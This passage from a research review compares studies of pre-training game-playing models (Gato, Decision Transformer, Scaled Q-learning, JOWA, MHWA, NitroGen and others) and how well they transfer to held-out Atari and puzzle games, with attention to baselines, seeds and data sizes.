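The controls make this result fairly convincing for Boxing. All four models had the same architecture, recordings and fine-tuning procedure. The procedure used a low learning rate and only 10,000 updates, which would normally favour a pre-trained model. A bug in the fine-tuning is unlikely, because the same procedure worked on a pole-balancing task and a robot assembly task, where pre-training on all the data gave the best results. The main weaknesses are that the result covers only one game and that the researchers evaluated only one pre-trained model of each kind.

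The researchers attribute the result to Boxing's images looking very different from the rest of the data. That would easily explain why pre-training on photographs and text failed. It is less convincing for the model pre-trained only on Atari, whose data included dozens of games with the same blocky graphics, palette and controls. The explanation covers that model only if Boxing looks unusual even among Atari games. This is possible, since few of them show two large figures from above, but the researchers didn't test it. Elsewhere they mention differences in controls and strategy, which could hurt transfer even between games that look alike.

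Overfitting is another possibility. Gato's Atari recordings contain about 1.8 billion tokens, while its standard pre-training schedule processes about 524 billion. If the Atari-only model followed the same schedule, it went through its data nearly 300 times. Parisotto and colleagues had already found that a network trained too long on its source games transfers worse.

A third factor is that Boxing is easy to learn from recordings. The maximum score is 100, and three of the four multi-game models that Lee and colleagues list scored above 90. A model trained from scratch on plenty of expert episodes may have had little room to improve. This could explain a tie at the larger data sizes, but not a loss.

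Two other findings are relevant to OpenAI's questions. Reed and colleagues chose not to report prediction loss on held-out data because it did not correlate well with scores on the new tasks, so likelihood alone would have been a poor measure of the benefit. They also compared three model sizes on simulated block-stacking, and the larger models generally needed fewer episodes to adapt. They did not compare model sizes on Boxing, so a larger model might have done better there.

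### Fine-tuning on five held-out games

Lee and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion the same year. Their largest Decision Transformer achieved an interquartile mean of 126% of human performance across its 41 training games, while the play it learned from averaged 101%. In Breakout it scored 291, compared with 36 for the joint IMPALA agent. Agents trained on one game each still did better overall.

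The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on each of the five held-out games, using 1% of the recordings. The paper gives this amount inconsistently, as 1 million steps and as 1% of a 50-million-step dataset, which is 500,000 steps. The appendix confirms the lower figure. The discrepancy probably arose because pre-training used two 50-million-step runs per game. Either amount is close to OpenAI's first reduction, to 1 million steps.

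They compared the Decision Transformer with four other ways of pre-training:

- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates the future reward of each action, like DQN, but is designed for fixed recordings.
- Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) learns to pick out the true next frame from a set of alternatives.
- A method based on the language model BERT hides parts of a recording and learns to identify what is missing.
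- Attentive contrastive learning (ACL) does the same, but also predicts actions.

After fine-tuning, the Decision Transformer performed best in all five games. CPC and BERT did worse, and ACL's extra action prediction made little difference. All five pre-trained models beat a CQL model trained from scratch on the same 1% of the data.

The ranking is good evidence that the Decision Transformer was the best of these methods. If anything, the comparison favoured CPC, BERT and ACL, because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned those at many points during pre-training and reported the best result. The Decision Transformer had one advantage over CQL, since each of its fine-tuning updates used 256 samples and each of CQL's used 32. But when they tried larger batches for CQL, its results barely changed.

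The experiment is much weaker evidence of how much pre-training helped, because CQL is the only model trained from scratch. A Decision Transformer trained from scratch might also have beaten CQL. The fairest comparison is between CQL with and without pre-training, and there pre-training did help. This suggests that the 41 games contain something useful for the other five, but it doesn't show how much of it the Decision Transformer used.

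Fine-tuned scores rose as the Decision Transformer grew from 10 to 200 million parameters, while CQL's scores were erratic and fell sharply for larger models. But without a Decision Transformer trained from scratch at each size for comparison, it is unclear whether the benefit of pre-training also grew with size. The larger models were already better at the 41 training games, so they may simply be better learners.

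The main models were also each trained with only one seed. The researchers trained the 40-million-parameter model with five seeds and got an IQM of 95% on the training games, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but scores after fine-tuning on 1% of the data could vary more.

Xu and Lee (2022) claim in a post on Google's research blog, *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, that the model adapts to new games better than models trained with other popular pre-training methods. The experiment supports this claim, but it lacks the baseline needed to support the paper's broader conclusion that pre-training on other games helps a model learn a new one quickly.

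### Pre-training on videos of modern games

The tests in *NitroGen* include that baseline but use modern commercial games instead of Atari. The model has 500 million parameters and learned from 40,000 hours of online videos covering more than 1,000 games. The researchers chose videos in which the player's controller appears on screen, and trained another network to read the buttons and joysticks from the picture. This network identified button presses with 96% accuracy. From a single frame, NitroGen predicts the next 16 actions.

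The researchers tested transfer to two games. For each, they left the game out of pre-training, then fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of play from it. They compared this model with one trained from scratch using the same architecture, data and computing budget. They measured the relative increase in the share of tasks completed, so an increase from 20% to 30% would count as 50%.

| Held-out game | Measure | Relative gain from pre-training |
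| --- | --- | --- |
| Roguelike seen from an angle | Average over several data sizes | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Average over several data sizes | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Combat, 30 hours of data | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Navigation, 30 hours of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Tasks specific to the game, 30 hours of data | 5% |

Thirty hours falls between OpenAI's full dataset and its first reduction.

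The researchers think the role-playing game gained more because the training videos contain more games like it. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours, while the roguelike's style and mechanics are less common. The results by task fit this explanation, since fighting and finding a route are useful in many games. But two games are too few to confirm it, and the benchmark averages only three tasks per game, so the 52% gain may come from a single combat task.

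Because both models had the same computing budget, the one trained from scratch may have stopped too early, so *NitroGen* shows only that pre-training helps when training time is limited. This is still the clearest positive result of the four studies.

### Why the two large Atari studies disagree

The difference in baselines could explain the disagreement by itself. If pre-training on other Atari games did nothing for a Transformer, Reed and colleagues would find no benefit on Boxing, as they did. Lee and colleagues could still find that their pre-trained Transformer beats a CQL model trained from scratch, simply because CQL is the weaker method, as it was on the 41 training games. The gain from pre-training CQL is the main evidence that the games share something useful.

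The choice of test games probably matters too. Rusu and colleagues found that transfer helped on most Atari games but hurt on a few, so it could fail on one game and still help on most. Boxing may also be an unlucky choice because few Atari games closely resemble it. By contrast, the five games that Lee and colleagues held out closely resemble some of their training games. Demon Attack and Phoenix are vertical shooters like Space Invaders, and Breakout has a ball and paddle like Pong. Boxing was one of Lee and colleagues' 41 training games, so the two studies have no test game in common.

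Lee and colleagues pre-trained on almost 160 billion tokens of Atari play, nearly 90 times as many as Gato had, though the ratio is approximate because the two models divide play into tokens differently. Lee and colleagues also randomly cropped and rotated the images, which makes memorising them harder. If the amount of data is the main reason for the disagreement, that counts against OpenAI's recipe, because its ten source games would give about 3.9 billion tokens, much closer to Gato's Atari data than to the larger dataset.

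Gato learned almost entirely from expert episodes, while the Decision Transformer learned from both beginners and experts. Xu and Lee call the two projects complementary, because Gato covers a wider range of environments and theirs a wider range of experience. Lee and colleagues also trained 40-million-parameter models on only the best 10% of episodes from each game. This improved a model that simply imitates, as Gato does, but made the Decision Transformer worse. Each study therefore used data that suited its model. The test covered only games from the training set, so it remains unclear how training on weak play affects transfer to a new game.

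The baseline is the most important of these differences, because without a matched baseline it is unclear whether the Decision Transformer result contradicts Gato's. The Boxing test has better controls, but one game is weak evidence about Atari in general. Training a Decision Transformer from random weights on the same five games would be the most direct way to resolve the disagreement.

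## Results from models that also learn values, frames or network weights

Besides imitation models, researchers have pre-trained models that estimate how much reward each action will bring, predict how the screen will change, or produce the weights of a policy. Two studies of such models compared a pre-trained Atari model with the same model trained from scratch, and both found positive transfer. Lee and colleagues did not make this comparison for their Decision Transformer.

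### Learning the value of each action

In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) pre-trained one network on recordings of 40 Atari games. Their method, Scaled Q-learning, is a larger version of CQL, which Lee and colleagues used as their baseline trained from scratch.

The network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted future reward after action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards

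r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The maximum lets the network combine the good parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording starts well and ends badly, while another passes through the same situation and ends well. The good start then gets credit for the good ending, although no single player did both.

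The danger is that an action missing from the recordings may get a very high estimate, with no data to correct it. CQL therefore adds a penalty,

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the sum is over all actions and a is the recorded one. Reducing this penalty lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions relative to the recorded one.

Learning values helps most when the recorded play is weak. Kumar and colleagues trained models on only the first 20% of each DQN run, where play averaged 51% of human performance. Scaled Q-learning reached an interquartile mean (IQM) of 78%, compared with 31% for a Decision Transformer. With recordings from all stages of training, the two methods scored almost the same, at 114% and 112%.

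Lee and colleagues found that CQL got worse as its network grew. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the type of network, because CQL improved with size when they used ResNets, a standard design from image recognition. The CQL model that Lee and colleagues trained from scratch was therefore probably a weaker baseline than it could have been.

For the transfer test, Kumar and colleagues used the same five held-out games as Lee and colleagues, with 1% of one DQN run per game, or 500,000 steps. They kept only the image encoder, the layers that turn pixels into features, and gave the remaining layers new random weights. The pre-trained model scored 45% higher than the same network trained from scratch and beat the other methods by 82% on average.

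The 45% gain is the better measure of transfer because it has a matched baseline. It must come from the way the encoder processes images, since the layers that turn features into action values started from scratch in both the model and its baseline. But the researchers ran their main experiments with one seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The 82% figure reflects several differences between methods. For example, one competing method had learned to fill in hidden parts of frames, and its encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning while the Scaled Q-learning encoder kept learning.

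The test also included a Decision Transformer with and without pre-training. Comparing the two could help explain why Lee and colleagues disagree with Reed and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues chart both results but don't state or discuss the difference, and report only that Scaled Q-learning did better than both.

### Learning from recordings or from new play

These tests use offline fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of recordings, as in OpenAI's request. In online fine-tuning, the model plays the new game and learns from its own attempts, so it also has to discover which actions score points.

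Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model online on altered versions of three of its training games. The new Freeway had buses and faster traffic, Hero started at level 5, and Breakout hid its bricks except just after the ball hit one. After 3 million frames of play, the model did much better than the same network trained from scratch, and it also beat an ordinary DQN trained on about 16 times as much play. The researchers ran each test only twice, but the advantage was large.

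The same approach failed on Space Invaders, a game new to the model, where none of the pre-trained encoders tested worked well. Space Invaders was also one of the five games in the offline test, where the model had recordings to learn from. The researchers suspect that the model failed because it explored poorly, which matters less when the recordings contain good play.

Poor exploration may not fully explain the failure. In the altered games, the model also started with random decision layers and had to find good actions by itself, yet it succeeded, perhaps because its encoder already picked out the objects that matter in those games. One failed game isn't enough evidence to tell whether poor exploration or the encoder was responsible.

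### Predicting frames, rewards and values together

Cheng and colleagues trained JOWA (Jointly-Optimized World-Action model), a single Transformer that predicts the next frame, the reward, whether the game ends, and the value of each action. All four predictions shape the same internal features, and the value estimates transfer to a new game along with the rest of the model.

JOWA also plans. In the transfer test it looked two steps ahead, or about 0.13 seconds, as follows:

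1. It picks the two actions with the highest estimated values.
2. For each, it predicts the reward and the next frame.
3. From each predicted frame, it tries the two most promising actions and predicts again.
4. It scores each path as r₀ + γr₁ + γ² · max Q(s₂, a), which is the predicted reward on the way plus the estimated value of the final situation.
5. It plays the first action of the best path.

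Cheng and colleagues pre-trained on 10 million steps from each of 15 games, the same amount per game as in OpenAI's full recipe. However, they sampled the steps from DQN-Replay, which mixes play from good and weaker policies.

They then fine-tuned JOWA separately on five held-out games: Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Robotank and Yars' Revenge. For each game they used only 5,000 steps of expert play, which is less than six minutes of play and a twentieth of OpenAI's smallest dataset. The largest JOWA model, with 150 million parameters, reached an IQM of 0.647 on the DQN-normalised scale. The same model trained from scratch reached 0.181, even with ten times as many updates.

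Pre-training helped in all five games. In Robotank, where it had hurt the networks of Parisotto and colleagues, it raised the score from 11 to 25. It also raised the Pong score from 8.8 to 17.7 and the Ms. Pac-Man score from 787 to 2,017, although all 15 source games involve shooting and these two games don't. A close match with a source game can't easily explain these two gains.

The result also suggests that OpenAI's recipe provides enough pre-training data for positive transfer. JOWA learned from roughly 6 billion tokens, about 1.5 times what the recipe would produce. Lee and colleagues' study used far more, 160 billion.

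Larger JOWA models had higher IQMs after fine-tuning, with 0.498, 0.603 and 0.647 at 40, 70 and 150 million parameters. But the median fell from 0.715 to 0.615 between the 70 and 150 million parameter models. Cheng and colleagues trained only the largest size from scratch, so they can't show whether the benefit of pre-training grows with model size.

The quality of the new recordings also mattered. With 5,000 steps from all stages of a DQN's training, the largest model's IQM fell to 0.511, and with steps from only the first fifth of training it fell to 0.383. The lower score is still twice that of the model trained from scratch on expert recordings.

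### Which training target transfers best

Cheng and colleagues also pre-trained other methods on the same 15 games and fine-tuned them on the same 5,000 steps.

| Model | Parameters | What it learns in pre-training | IQM on the new games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JOWA, from scratch | 150 million | No pre-training | 0.181 |
| Behavioural cloning | 120 million | Actions | 0.205 |
| Scaled Q-learning | 80 million | Action values | 0.355 |
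| Decision Transformer | 200 million | Actions, returns and rewards | 0.377 |
| FICC | 85 million | How frames change, then action values | 0.575 |
| JOWA | 150 million | Frames, rewards and action values | 0.647 |

The two models that learned how the games respond to actions did best, and plain imitation did worst. This suggests that predicting frames helps transfer more than predicting actions alone. It would also support a literal reading of OpenAI's request, in which the generative model covers whole trajectories.

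Only JOWA has a baseline trained from scratch, so the table does not show how much the other methods gained from pre-training. The behavioural cloning result is also weak evidence about OpenAI's version of the experiment, because this model copied play of mixed quality. The small dataset may have hurt Scaled Q-learning, which has to relearn everything after the image encoder. Cheng and colleagues also had to write their own version of Scaled Q-learning because the published code did not run as released.

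Planning raised the largest JOWA model's IQM on the 15 training games from 51% to 79% of human performance. Without planning, JOWA was about level with the Decision Transformer, which scored 50%. The researchers did not test JOWA without planning on the held-out games, so much of its lead there could come from planning rather than from better features. Planning depends on the learned frame and reward predictions, so this would still be a benefit of modelling the game, but it would not mean that frame prediction improves a model that simply chooses its next action.

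Smaller experiments on six training games suggest that models perform best when they learn both frames and values. A 40-million-parameter JOWA reached an IQM of 112%. Removing the frame, reward and game-end predictions reduced this to 66%, though it also made planning impossible. When training the value estimates no longer changed the Transformer's features, the IQM fell to 31%, so features learned only by predicting the game were a poor basis for choosing actions, at least in this design.

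In the five-game test, Cheng and colleagues report one result per game, taken from the best-scoring snapshot during fine-tuning, which tends to inflate scores. With only five results, the IQM is just the average of the middle three. The gap between JOWA and the version trained from scratch is too large for these problems to explain, but they could change the order of methods with similar scores.

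### A repeat with three seeds

In October 2026, *MHWA* repeated this held-out test with three seeds and a different model, which has 77 million parameters. One part of the model summarises the recent past at a coarser time scale. The other part predicts every token, using that summary to select which of its specialised sub-networks to run. *MHWA* pre-trained the model on 14 of JOWA's 15 games and reused JOWA's frame compressor, so the repeat is not fully independent.

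The average IQM was 0.643, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 between seeds. This almost equals the result of the largest JOWA model, which has about twice as many parameters. The results for individual games were much less even:

| Game | Random play | DQN | JOWA, from scratch | JOWA, pre-trained | MHWA, pre-trained (mean of three seeds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravitar | 173 | 473 | 83 | 273 | 311 |
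| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 3,086 | 787 | 2,017 | 1,805 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Robotank | 2.2 | 63.9 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 |
| Yars' Revenge | 3,093 | 18,090 | 6,507 | 17,506 | 17,699 |

The new model almost matched DQN in Pong and Yars' Revenge, but in Robotank it scored no more than JOWA trained from scratch. The IQM leaves out this failure because Robotank was the worst game for every seed. The spread between seeds is small partly by luck, because the seed with the lowest score in Ms. Pac-Man (1,438, against about 2,000 for the other two) had the highest in Gravitar, and the differences largely cancelled out.

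The repeat in *MHWA* makes it less likely that JOWA's high score after fine-tuning was a fluke. It adds less to the evidence for transfer, because *MHWA* has no baseline trained from scratch. The smaller model's success also suggests that architecture can matter as much as size, so any minimum size for useful pre-training probably depends on the architecture.

### Adapting a world model to new puzzle games

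The best evidence on the number of source games comes from outside Atari. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (November 2026) uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Its world model predicts the next frame from the last three frames and actions. In a new game, it predicts each step before seeing the result, then trains on that step and a sample of earlier ones.

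The main experiment measured how well the model learned individual rules, such as a tile that rotates any piece placed on it. The score counted only the cells that a rule changes, because copying the previous frame would get almost 99% of all cells right. A model pre-trained on 16 or 17 games averaged 69.1%, compared with 35.0% for one trained from scratch. Without any training on the new game, the pre-trained model scored 18.4%. Pre-training therefore gave the model little direct knowledge of the new games but helped it learn them much faster. The researchers chose the training settings using pre-trained models, which may have put the model trained from scratch at a disadvantage.

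In the study's separate test of pre-training data, the share of frames with every cell predicted correctly after 1,000 adaptation steps rose from 26.8% with two source games to 35.3% with 20. The larger set also contained more data, but 20 games had given better results than four when the amounts of data were similar. Accuracy on the cells that changed rose from 64.8% to 68.5% with eight games, then levelled off. If Atari behaves similarly, OpenAI's ten source games would provide most of this gain, but this comparison is only rough because Atari games run in real time.

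Better predictions also improved play. The researchers combined the world model with a simple program that explores by choosing actions whose predicted results are unfamiliar. The program's score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 100. Most of the gain came from training the model during play, since a pre-trained model with fixed weights reached only 0.18. This test did not include a world model trained from scratch, so it does not show how much pre-training adds to the score.

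### Generating the weights of a policy

Liu and Ye (2026), in *Policy Network Diffusion*, built a generative model of policies' network weights instead of their play. They did the work at Tencent in 2024 and published it in November 2026. Their system is a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators. It learns to remove noise from the weights of trained policies, and can then turn pure noise into the weights of a new policy.

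The researchers first trained a policy for each game with PPO, then continued training and saved 200 versions of its weights. A second network compressed these weights, and the diffusion model learned to generate the compressed weights. To extend the method to new games, they replaced the game's label with recordings of expert play and trained on 20 Atari games.

On eight unseen games, the generated policies played badly at first. They scored higher than PPO's standard starting weights in four games and lower in the other four. After further reinforcement learning, the networks that started from generated weights scored highest in all eight. The gain was large in Star Gunner (49,220 against 21,020 for the standard weights) but small in Defender (31,190 against 30,080).

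Liu and Ye report one score per game and no variation between seeds, so the smaller gains could be chance. They also don't explain which recordings they gave the diffusion model for the unseen games. If the model needs expert play from a new game, someone must already have a good player for that game. The most important missing baseline is a network that starts with the weights of a policy trained on one of the 20 source games. Parisotto and colleagues had already shown that reused weights can speed up learning in some games, so the diffusion model may add little to ordinary weight transfer.
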